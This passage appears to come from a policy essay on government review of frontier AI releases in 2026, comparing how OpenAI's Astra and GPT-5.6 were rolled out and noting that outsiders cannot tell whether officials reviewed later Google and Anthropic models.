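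In its safety report, OpenAI (2026) calls Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. GPT-5.6 was below that level, yet the government at first limited it to about 20 approved companies. The more dangerous model seems to have had an easier launch. Astra's safeguards may have been better, or Altman may have been right that the next review would go more smoothly. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for the gradual start. It had delayed the model to add safety testing, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the early access was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. Because OpenAI chose to limit the release itself, officials may have had little to ask for.

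Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in the autumn. Both companies had attended the August meeting, and Anthropic had promised early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier, so officials may well have tested all three. But outsiders cannot tell from a launch whether a review took place or what it changed. A business that builds on Fable 5.2 has to rely on what Anthropic discloses, and even if it knew the review had gone well, it would not know how officials would react if someone found a new bypass the following week.
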